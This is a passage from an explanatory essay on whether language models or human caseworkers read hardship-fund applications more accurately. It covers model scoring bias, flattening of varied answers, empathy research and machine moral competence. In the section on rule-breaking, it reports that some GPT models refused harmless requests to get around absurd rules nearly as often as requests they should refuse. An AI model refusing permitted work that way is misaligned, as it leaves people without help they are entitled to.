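The scores in that study were largely unrelated to applicants' backgrounds, but other research has linked admissions essays to family income. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) analysed 60,000 applications to the University of California and found that the essays' content and style were more strongly related to household income than SAT scores were. Lira and colleagues think that personal qualities may be spread more evenly across backgrounds than topics and style are. They also point out that the California essays were several hundred words long, and that longer texts can reveal more about a writer's background. Alvero and colleagues suggest that other documents may show the same link with class, such as "written attempts to secure housing", which are similar to hardship fund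 applications.

Language models' writing resembles that of people from some social backgrounds more than others. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reports an experiment in which several language models wrote admissions essays and classifiers trained on real applications guessed the writers' backgrounds. Depending on the model, the classifiers attributed 74% to 90% of the essays to applicants with college-educated parents, and 60% to 95% to applicants from private schools. In the real data, 85% of applicants had attended public schools. This is evidence about how models write, and they may understand a wider range of writing than they produce, but it gives some idea of the kind of essay a model treats as normal.

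In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the best open model's agreement with human raters was about 0.6, but models marked the mechanics of writing strictly. The paper suggests that human raters adjust their expectations when they have background information about the writer, whereas a model without it may judge the writer against an idealised native speaker. If that is right, an applicant who writes to the hardship fund in a third language could lose marks for grammar even though it isn't in the rubric. The paper recommends estimating such errors from a small set of human-marked texts and correcting for them, which works only if the human marks are sound.

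Telling the model who the writer is has its own risks. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical pieces of student writing. It gave lower scores when the student's profile mentioned a low income or an underperforming public school. In a hardship fund, a low income is a reason to score an applicant higher.

Later results don't all point in that direction. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of "a student" with their ratings of the same student with a demographic label added. In college counselling, models rated African American female students higher than the unlabelled student, although research has found that people underestimate African American students. When the description was negative but vague, with no grades or other figures,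 nearly every labelled group got higher ratings than the unlabelled student. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which both the size and the direction of such bias changed from one model version to the next. A fund would therefore have to test its system again after updating the model.

### Models that make people more alike

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) instructed four models from 2023 to answer questions as members of 16 groups in the United States, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. They collected 100 answers to each question for each group. They also recruited 3,200 people to answer either as themselves or as members of a group they didn't belong to.

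The models' answers often resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. The paper's term for this is *misportrayal*. It occurred in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures when the question was what life is like for people with impaired vision. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border", as if blindness would be central to a blind person's view of the subject. The likely cause is that online text seldom records who wrote it. Where a group's name appears, the writer may well be an outsider talking about the group.

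The models' answers were also less varied than people's, which the paper calls *flattening*. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible categories of answer. Their answers about being non-binary repeatedly mentioned others ignoring a non-binary person's pronouns, while the human participants brought up complications, such as using both "he" and "they". When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, GPT-4 produced nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers.

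The hardship fund's model reads what an applicant has written rather than speaking in the applicant's place. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal, because the identity labels hardly changed the answers. Their study is therefore only indirect evidence that a model will misread an applicant. The risk of misreading is greatest when the statement gives little detail and the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about people like the applicant.

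For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages each, and collected 588 morals from readers in matching countries. One reader wrote of a Korean novel, "Fate takes strange paths." Wu and Piper also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models to write morals for the same summaries, answering like a native speaker from the relevant country.

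The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer in meaning to individual readers' morals than two readers' morals in the same language were to each other. In a separate survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. But the two models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". The models' morals also tended to emphasize widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and put less emphasis on power, achievement and pleasure. This last result is less certain because Wu and Piper used language models to label the values.

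Culture explained little of the variation among the human readers. Two morals in the same language were only slightly more similar than two in different languages (about 0.43 versus 0.42), so most of the differences were between individuals. This makes the result more relevant to a hardship fund, which has to notice what is particular to each applicant.

A model can agree with people better than they agree with one another, as happened both here and in the admissions study. Suppose three readers score an account at 3, 6 and 9. Their scores differ from each other by an average of 4 points, but a model that gives a 6 differs from them by an average of only 2. A model that reliably scores near the middle will therefore do well on measures of agreement, even if only the reader who gave the 9 noticed the detail that mattered.

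### Why an unusual account gets a typical reading

Part of the explanation is how language models learn. During training, a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text and receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards models for producing more likely text and so displaces rarer kinds.

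In principle, though, training preserves rare accounts in their proper proportion. If 90 out of 100 accounts of leaving a violent home mention fear, training penalizes a model least when it gives fear a 90% probability. The rare accounts drop out later, for instance when someone asks the model for its single best answer. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the further training companies use to make models behave acceptably made the two GPT models' answers less varied.

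A score is a single best answer, and simple arithmetic shows what that does to an unusual case. Suppose the hardship fund somehow knew how much help 100 past applicants with flat statements had really needed. For 90 of them the right score was 4, and for the other 10 it was 11. If a model can't tell the two groups apart from what they wrote, the score that gives the smallest average squared error is the mean:

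(0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 11) = 4.7

Everyone's score, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 5. That is only one point too high for the 90, whom the fund would have refused anyway, but six points too low for the other 10, whom the fund now refuses as well. This happens without any prejudice or any mistakes in the imaginary training data.

Better information can separate the 10 from the 90. A court order in the file or a remark that the partner has found the new address might be enough. But the model has to give that detail more weight than everything in the statement that looks ordinary, and it may not have learned to do so if few past files contained such details.

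### How a current model might read the flat statement

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and the others that researchers tested on emotions and stories, and RoBERTa and ChatGPT 3.5 are older still, so their results on emotion tests probably understate what current models can do. The tendency towards typical responses has persisted. It appeared in 2023 models that spoke for groups, in later models that wrote morals for stories, and in the 2026 models that Corsi and colleagues tested, which bunched UK students' marks in the low 60s. Wang and colleagues expected newer models to have the same problem as long as they learned from online text in the same way, but made no claim about models that learn from human feedback.

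A current model would very likely pick out the facts in the applicant's statement, such as the £40 and the friend with a sofa. If asked, it could probably explain that people sometimes describe terrifying events without emotion. The fund needs to know whether these facts and this knowledge affect the score the model gives.

The fund could find out by scoring pairs of statements, much as the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment did with student writing. Someone would rewrite 50 old statements, changing only the tone. If the tearful versions scored two points higher, the applicant's 5 would partly reflect tone, which would be hard to defend on any rubric item except the one about suffering. The fund should also try pairs with the same tone and one decisive difference, such as whether the violent partner knows where the applicant is staying. These scores should differ a lot. If they hardly differ, the model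 is probably scoring the kind of statement rather than what this applicant has said.

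## Whether empathy makes a reviewer's reading more accurate

The hardship fund has a caseworker read refused statements in the hope that a person will notice what the model missed. Many people would say this can work because a person can read with empathy. Whether empathy makes a reading more accurate is largely an empirical question. Psychologists have tested several versions of it, and the results are less encouraging than the fund would hope.

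### The parts of empathy

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy that "everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Most researchers do, however, distinguish three things called empathy. A caseworker who can tell from the flatly worded statement that the applicant was terrified is using cognitive empathy, and one whose stomach tightens at the line about the locked door is feeling affective empathy. The third, empathic concern, is caring about the other person's welfare and being moved to help, which might lead a caseworker to stay late to phone a refuge.

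People can have some parts of empathy without others. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) notes that patients with psychopathy can be very good at recognising emotions while feeling no remorse. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes some people with the opposite difficulty, who respond appropriately to other people's emotions but struggle to work out what those people know or believe.

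Calls for "empathetic interpretation" of an applicant's account tend to treat cognitive empathy, shared feeling and concern as one thing. The score needs only cognitive empathy, because it depends on correct beliefs about the applicant. Shared feeling and concern may help the caseworker form those beliefs. Fear might draw their attention to the detail that matters, and concern might keep them reading to the last page. But feeling and concern might also mislead the caseworker. Schaich Borg and Read point out that if someone believes another person is sad, feels sad with them and tries to help, many people would call that empathy even if the other person wasn't sad.

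### Whether machines are shut out in principle

Montemayor and colleagues argue that no AI system can have empathy, however much the technology improves. They write about medical care, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Empathy is imagining how a particular situation feels to a particular person, guided by one's own emotional responses to them.
2. Those responses direct attention to what matters to that person. They are not an inference from rules, or from comparing the other person's expression with one's own inner states.
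3. AI systems can only make inferences of that kind.
4. So AI systems cannot empathise.

The paper accepts that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, and language models already do well on tests of it. It also says the argument does not depend on whether machines have conscious feelings. A person can give empathy without being in any special inner state, as long as they attentively follow the other person's emotional shifts and aim to help.

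That concession makes premise 3 harder to defend. If empathy doesn't require a particular feeling, there must be another reason to rule out a system that follows the shifts in a person's account. Montemayor and colleagues say that AI lacks agency and any intention to help, so its results are right only by accident even when they match an empathic person's. This is unconvincing for a score, because a thermometer has no intentions either and its readings aren't accidental. If a model detected fear in 95 of 100 flat statements from frightened applicants, it would be reliable in the sense that matters to an applicant.

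The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a review of research in this area, objects that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, both of which an AI system could plausibly do.

Montemayor and colleagues describe one way in which empathy makes a professional more accurate. Patients often start with hints, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and reveal more once they sense that the doctor is responding to them. The doctor then has a better history to work from. This depends on the patient choosing to say more, so it requires a conversation. A caseworker reading a statement written three weeks earlier can't get the applicant to add to it by reading with empathy. Some people may also say less to a human. One participant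 in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, would hold things back from a human doctor "for risk of being judged".

### Empathy that costs something

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that a chatbot's empathy doesn't convey real care, an argument that would apply even to a machine that read people perfectly. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, gives the reasoning. Empathy takes time, thought and emotional effort, which people have in limited supply and give mostly to those close to them, so giving it to someone shows that the person matters. A chatbot replies without that effort and would answer anyone else just as warmly. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) similarly proposes that human empathy leads people to expect closeness and future commitment,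 and that it stops doing so when it takes little effort or is automated.

Critics reply that the value of empathy can't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the giver. A child benefits from a parent's empathy whether or not the child recognises it as genuine. Attitudes to AI can also change. In a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people told that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic than people told that its motives were manipulative or that it had none. On the effort that empathy takes, the critics cite a 2022 study by Yossi Hasson and colleagues, in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more likely to hug a member of another social group. The recipient would hardly value the hug less on learning that the hugger thought of empathy as unlimited.

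The example of the hug is a weak counterexample because the hug still took someone's time, whatever they believed about empathy. The example of the parent is better, but it shows that empathy can benefit a child, while Perry's claim is about what empathy communicates. The critics also concede that machines may never achieve affective empathy.

Perry's argument has less force at the hardship fund than it would between friends. The caseworker opens the file because it is next in the queue and the fund pays them to, not because they chose this applicant over other people. The applicant may still value the time the caseworker takes from a limited day. However, a caseworker can spend an hour on a statement and misread it.

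### Different jobs need different parts

Schaich Borg and Read suggest that developers stop arguing about "true" empathy and ask which abilities each use requires. They compare three medical uses. A system that answers health questions online has to phrase its answers so that people aren't too frightened or ashamed to ask again. An assistant for elderly or disabled people has to be sensitive to each user's needs and vulnerabilities. Many researchers think that patients in long-term care or therapy have to feel that their provider really cares.

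The fund's work divides in a similar way. Scoring the statement takes accurate beliefs about the applicant, writing the refusal letter takes tact, and seeing the applicant every week until they have permanent housing probably takes empathic concern as well. In a small fund, one person may do all three, and colleagues who have seen that person comfort a crying applicant may assume that they also score statements accurately.

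Even feeling empathy and expressing it are separate. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to support a language model that was playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Participants' ratings of their own natural empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it, as scored by another language model. About 22% of their messages went against guidance on empathic communication, for example by saying, "You just need to move on". Feedback from an AI coach led to reliable improvement in 21.6% of the people who received it, compared with 2.9% of those who received no feedback. So a fund could train its caseworkers to write better letters, but the letters wouldn't show whether the caseworkers had understood the applicants any better.

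### Imagining another person's view

If empathy improves accuracy, people should read others better when they deliberately put themselves in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), tested this in 25 experiments by comparing participants who were told to adopt another person's perspective with participants who weren't. Participants had to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict what their spouse would like.

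The instruction didn't consistently help, although most people the researchers asked beforehand expected it to. Overall, if it had any effect, it made judgements slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made people more confident in them. It did make participants less egocentric, meaning they relied less on their own reactions to judge the other person's, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

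In the last experiment, some participants talked to the other person about the opinions they would later have to predict, and their predictions were much better. Eyal calls this "perspective getting", as opposed to perspective taking, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Don't Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask*. These participants did not seem to notice their advantage, since they were no more confident than those who had only imagined the other person's perspective.

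The likely reason is that imagining adds no information. A caseworker who pictures the night the applicant left can draw only on the statement, some past cases and their own life. They may decide that someone so calm can't have been in much danger, or that they must have been in shock, and the statement is consistent with both. Calling to ask whether the partner knows the new address would take five minutes, and the answer might decide the case.

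None of the tasks was much like reading a long account of hardship. The experiments also tested the effect of being told to imagine the other person's view, and some participants who weren't told to presumably did so anyway. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about the empathy readers feel unprompted. But they make it doubtful that adding "put yourself in the applicant's shoes" to the caseworkers' manual would improve any scores, and it might make caseworkers more confident in the scores they already give.

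### Reviewers who have been through it

A fund might expect reviewers who share an applicant's experience to read the application more accurately. Sara Hodges and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Giving Birth to Empathy* (2010). New mothers talked on video about what motherhood was like, and later reported what they had been thinking at particular moments. Other women watched the videos and guessed those thoughts. Some were new mothers, some were pregnant for the first time, and some had no children. Having had the same experience made little difference to how accurately the viewers guessed, but it had more effect on how much concern they felt.

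Even that concern may not last. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015), Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren asked people to judge someone who was failing to cope with hardship. In one study, people taking part in an icy plunge read about a man who backed out. Those who had already done the plunge had less compassion for him than those still waiting to do it. The researchers found the same pattern with bullying and unemployment. People who had come through the experience tended to judge it easier to overcome, and were harder on someone who hadn't managed to. But people who had been bullied had more sympathy than others for a bullied teenager who coped well.

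A less compassionate reader could in principle be the more accurate one. But how hard an ordeal is shouldn't depend on whether the person judging it has recently finished it, so at least some of these readers misjudged the difficulty. Suppose the fund recruits a reviewer who left a violent partner and had a job and a flat within two months. This reviewer might give a lower score to an applicant who has gone back to their partner twice than a colleague with no idea what leaving is like would.

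These findings concern judgements of individual people, so they aren't evidence against asking people with lived experience to help design the application form. Those people give the fund information it lacks, much as the conversation gave participants information in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment.

### Whom empathy favours, and when it runs out

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects more broadly that empathy makes people unfair. People feel it more easily for those who are nearby, who resemble them, or whose suffering is easy to picture. Bloom mainly criticises affective empathy, and he thinks people do better by caring about others' welfare and reasoning about how to improve it. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues including Bloom, lists several of these tendencies. People empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic, racial or religious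 group, and they break norms of fairness to help someone they feel for.

The evidence cited for unfairness is a 1995 paper by Daniel Batson and colleagues, whose experiments included a decision much like the fund's. Participants heard about a seriously ill child on a waiting list for help. Those the researchers asked to imagine the child's feelings were much more likely to move the child up the list, past other children with a stronger claim. They had no reason to think the child's need had increased, but they had heard only that child's story.

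A caseworker who opens one refused file is in nearly the same position. If the statement is moving, they may raise the score from 5 to 8, and because the budget is fixed, that grant leaves less for applicants whose files stay closed. A flat statement evokes little empathy, so a caseworker who relies on feeling may pass over the same applicant that the model did.

Other psychologists reply that these limits are partly a matter of motivation. People often avoid empathy because it is hard work, and they may extend it further when they have a reason to. For example, Hasson and colleagues' participants became more willing to hug someone from another group. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that deliberately taking another person's perspective also makes people rely less on stereotypes, even though it doesn't make them more accurate. So a caseworker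 could partly correct for favouritism by making an extra effort with applicants who are unlike them. But empathy takes the most effort with those applicants, and the caseworker has other applicants waiting.

Tiredness makes empathy harder. Inzlicht and colleagues write that people become reluctant to empathise as they go on doing it. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) describes a review of 15 studies that compared written replies from AI and from health professionals. Raters who didn't know which was which tended to find the AI's replies more empathic. Howick, who directs a centre for empathic health care, blames working conditions that have "turned doctors into robots", and says that burned-out doctors struggle to stay empathic.

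Staff who read about violence and eviction all day plausibly have similar trouble. But these studies measured how willing people were to empathise and how warm their replies seemed, and either could decline without people becoming less accurate. A fund could check for a decline by having its caseworkers read the same few statements early in some shifts and late in others.

Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments and found that it did not tire or favour its own group. They tested the sympathy it expressed, which is poor evidence about its scores, since an earlier version of ChatGPT gave lower marks to identical student work when the student's profile mentioned a low income.

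### The same words with a different label

Whether or not empathy improves accuracy, recipients might still value it more when it comes from a person. Researchers have tested this by keeping a response the same and changing who people think wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine such studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Some believed an AI was generating it and others believed another participant was writing it, but every reply came from an AI.

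People who thought the reply came from a human rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

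The label mattered more for some parts of empathy than for others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that ratings were almost the same under both labels when researchers prompted the AI to show only that it understood the person's feelings. Ratings differed when the reply claimed to share the feelings or to care. Participants seemed willing to accept that a machine could understand them, and understanding is the part of empathy that scoring requires.

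Studies don't always find that people rate a response lower when it is labelled as AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote some of the advice and humans wrote the rest, but the labels were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, 500 participants saw the label on every page, and they rated advice labelled as human higher than advice labelled as AI for overall quality (3.91 against 3.60 out of 5) and emotional empathy. The label made no significant difference to the other two parts of empathy. In both experiments, people rated the AI's advice higher for quality than the humans' advice, whatever the label said. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than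 expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also found that people preferred the AI's responses to those of trained crisis responders, even when told who had written each one.

Participants in both of these projects judged replies to somebody else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own experiences. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may also have grown used to AI-written text, but Zhao's result from late 2025 counts against that. An applicant, like Rubin and colleagues' participants, would be reading a reply to their own account, so those results are the better guide to how a letter from the fund would come across.

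People's choices also differ from their ratings. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine themselves in 20 distressing situations and, for each, to choose between a human response and an AI response, both correctly labelled. In the first study, participants chose the human 57% of the time but rated the AI's responses higher. They also thought more effort had gone into the AI's responses, which is a problem for Perry's argument because people evidently perceive effort where nobody made any. The human responses came from five undergraduate research assistants, so the ratings may partly reflect a low standard of comparison. The preference for humans was modest, but it held in later studies, including one in which people wrote about events in their own lives.

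In their review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues describe the same combination: people rate AI's words as more empathic, lower their ratings when they learn an AI wrote them, and still tend to prefer a human. These findings are consistent, as *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out, because people are sometimes judging the response and sometimes its source.

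The most relevant result for an organisation that adds a human reviewer to an AI system comes from *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024). The researchers labelled medical advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. In a study of about 1,050 people, participants rated the jointly labelled advice no better than the AI-labelled advice, and rated both as less empathic and less reliable than advice from a human alone, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. A fund that adds "a member of our team has reviewed this decision" to an automated letter may therefore get little credit for the review, even if the caseworker read every word.

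### What the score needs and what the applicant may be owed

In Rubin and colleagues' studies, some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, although they would get no reply. They wanted a person to know, and they can't have been hoping for a more accurate judgement, since nobody was going to judge anything.

Some philosophers think people in distress have a claim to a human listener. One, writing in The Conversation about care and psychotherapy, argues that respect requires someone who can feel to acknowledge a person's suffering, and that giving this task to a machine treats the person as an object, as if it didn't matter whether anyone was listening. A hardship fund differs from therapy, and wanting a human reader doesn't prove a right to one. But the claim is about dignity and the right to be heard, so experiments on accuracy can't refute it, and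 an applicant who is owed a human reader is owed one even if the caseworker guesses feelings no better than the model does.

Applicants may value a human reading very highly even if it is no more accurate, so the labelling experiments can't justify letting a caseworker's impression replace a score. The better evidence on accuracy favours gathering more information. Eyal and colleagues' participants became more accurate when they talked to the other person, and Montemayor and colleagues' patients told an attentive doctor things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

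A fund therefore has to decide what it wants caseworkers to achieve. If it wants more accurate scores, it should give them time to phone applicants and a short list of facts to ask about. If it thinks applicants are owed a human reader, somebody has to read the whole statement carefully, even when the score is right and nothing will change. A caseworker who only skims the first paragraph before confirming the score serves neither purpose.

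## Moral intuition and how well machines reproduce it

The caseworker at the hardship fund might read the flat statement, see the score of 5 and feel sure that refusing this applicant would be wrong, without knowing which rubric item the model misjudged. This conviction is a *moral intuition*, a moral judgement that seems right at once, before the person has worked it out from any rule. Many people who say that software lacks a moral sense are thinking of intuitions. They assume that intuitions are worth taking seriously and that a machine can neither have nor imitate them.

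### What an intuition is worth

Philosophers who defend intuitions treat them as evidence. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that thoughtful people can see without proof that they have certain duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. He thought that when two duties conflict, no formula settles which takes priority, and people can reach only a probable opinion about what to do. Robert Audi, who has developed Ross's view, points out that an intuition can come slowly. Someone may think about a case for an hour before an answer seems right, and still not have inferred it from anything.

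In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer describes an intuition as a kind of appearance. He argues that if something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it unless they also have grounds for doubt. A straight stick looks bent in water, but anyone who knows about refraction has grounds to doubt that it is. By this standard, the caseworker has some justification for their conviction about the refusal, but would have less if they noticed that every refusal seems wrong to them after a long shift.

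The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), describes a moral intuition as a judgement that appears suddenly in the mind, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but no awareness of the steps behind it. He argues that people usually reason afterwards, to defend the judgement. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and tell nobody. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk to any baby the siblings might conceive. When an interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they tend to keep their judgement and look for another reason.

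Haidt's account gives grounds for doubting people's explanations of their moral judgments. If the caseworker overrides the score and writes "risk of homelessness" on the form, they may have found that reason after making up their mind. But Haidt's account doesn't refute Huemer's, because people can still be reacting to something that matters when they react quickly.

Intuitions differ from emotions, although Haidt thinks the two usually occur together. The caseworker may be furious with the violent partner but have no view about what the fund should do. Or they may feel little and still judge that letting a trustee's nephew jump the queue would be unfair.

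A *bias* is a systematic influence on a judgement from something that shouldn't affect it. It can be hard to tell from an intuition because the two may feel the same. For example, people judge strangers' characters from their faces, and when a face looks honest, they feel they are simply seeing that the person is honest. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that models also judge character from faces, and that their bias was larger than people's on competence, the only trait with comparable human data.

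Some quick judgements are expert pattern recognition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that these deserve trust when the work has regular patterns and the experts get enough feedback to learn them. A caseworker rarely finds out what happened to the people the fund refused. Even a caseworker who learned which of them had become homeless would still have to judge whether the fund had treated them fairly.

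### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

The best-known philosophical argument against moral machines says nothing about feelings. It starts from the claim that morality is *uncodifiable*:

1. Nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules.
2. Machines can only follow rules that somebody has written down.
3. So machines cannot make moral judgements.

Premise 1 comes mainly from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell thought that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong. In his view, a good person sees what a situation requires, and their list of rules is at best a rough record of what they have seen so far.

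Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. This would explain why the exceptions never run out. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. The hardship fund's rubric has the same problem with savings, which normally show that an applicant needs less help. Suppose this applicant's savings are in a joint account, and any withdrawal would reveal the applicant's town to the violent partner. The fund can add an exception for joint accounts, but it will then need another for joint accounts that the partner has forgotten about.

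Defenders of moral principles reply that a better rule would cover all these cases. Savings matter because they are money the applicant can use, so the rubric should have asked about "money the applicant can safely use". This improves the rubric and suggests that some apparent exceptions come from poor drafting, but someone still has to judge what is safe. Ross's position lies in between, since he lists a few duties without reducing how to weigh them to rules. Premise 1 is plausible if it claims only that people need judgement to apply any code.

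In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the uncodifiability argument against autonomous weapons. At the time, premise 2 fitted much of what researchers proposed. The philosopher Seth Lazar recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that people wanted to translate Kant's categorical imperative into programming languages. The premise still fits the Australian aged-care tool, which adds up points that people fixed in advance.

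A language model runs on exact instructions, but these describe how to multiply and add numbers, and nobody wrote one for moral questions such as those about joint accounts. The numbers came from training on text. Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this training was enough for at least some moral reasoning, without anyone programming a moral theory.

The argument works only if "rules" means the same thing in both premises. If it means principles that a person could write down and apply, premise 2 is false of systems that learn from examples. If it means any exact procedure, however long and unreadable, premise 2 is true, because the arithmetic is such a procedure. But a brain also follows rules in that sense, because it obeys the laws of physics, and McDowell and Dancy have given no reason to believe premise 1 on that reading. Whether some enormous calculation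 can track good moral judgement is then a question for experiments.

### Delphi, and what learning from examples left out

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was an early experiment of this kind. Its developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Without being given a rule about bears, it labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

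Delphi learned its raters' standard, much as an essay-scoring model does. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) cite research finding that Delphi's answers reflected liberal Western views and put autonomy ahead of community and divinity. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) credit systems like Delphi with modelling common intuitions effectively, but not with the deeper competence that moral reasoning requires. They cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models beat people on ethics datasets but made basic mistakes that people rarely make. Albrecht's team could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its morally relevant details.

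A system that learns from examples can still be rigid. An overview by MINT Research, Lazar's laboratory, describes a 2022 test of whether models knew when to break a rule. The models relied heavily on the rule's literal wording and on particular keywords. Lazar reports that his group more recently asked models for help getting around unjust or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and also made control requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Grok refused few of either, and Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar blames the way companies train the models, rather than a lack of ability. A fund that instructs a model to apply its rubric should therefore check what the model does when following the rubric would produce a silly result.

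### Right answers and right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argued that a machine would not be acting for the right reasons, even if it reached the same verdicts as a good person. This second argument doesn't depend on rules. They compared such a machine to a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He may kill only legitimate targets, but many people would still object to sending him.

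In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction that is easier to test. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it.

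Matching human verdicts demonstrates only performance. Kilov and colleagues explain why with an analogy from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would repeat their mistakes, such as assuming that dividing a number always makes it smaller. It would score 100% for agreement but still be unable to do mathematics.

Models may also answer correctly from memory, because they were trained on most of the published moral puzzles and the commentary on them. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the Nature paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that testers therefore need questions that are not in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother. A model that answers by resemblance to familiar cases might treat this as incest.

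Another recommendation is to vary the details of a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent judge's answer should change when the party is mentioned but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might.

Models can pass a test of moral judgment in one form and fail it in another. Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome that get steadily better or worse. Models put the steps of a ladder in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each step and various unrelated outcomes. If the models' judgments were coherent, they would pick the step more often as it improved, but the best models scored only between 70% and 80% for consistency. They could evidently tell which step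 was better, but often didn't apply that ordering when comparing the steps with other outcomes.

Haidt's work suggests the objection that people may be no more competent than the models if they also decide first and find their reasons later. This is a fair objection to treating a caseworker's written explanation as proof of competence. But competence in this sense requires only that a judgement change with the morally relevant facts and stay the same when other things change, and a quick intuition could do that without a good explanation. Researchers can test a person and a model for it in the same way, by changing the facts.

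For a single decision, a model's competence may not matter if its verdict is good. An applicant who should get a grant is no worse off if the model scored them correctly for a bad reason. But the fund will use the system on thousands of untested statements, and bad reasons stop producing good answers when the statements change. May and his co-authors therefore argue that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

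### Noticing what matters

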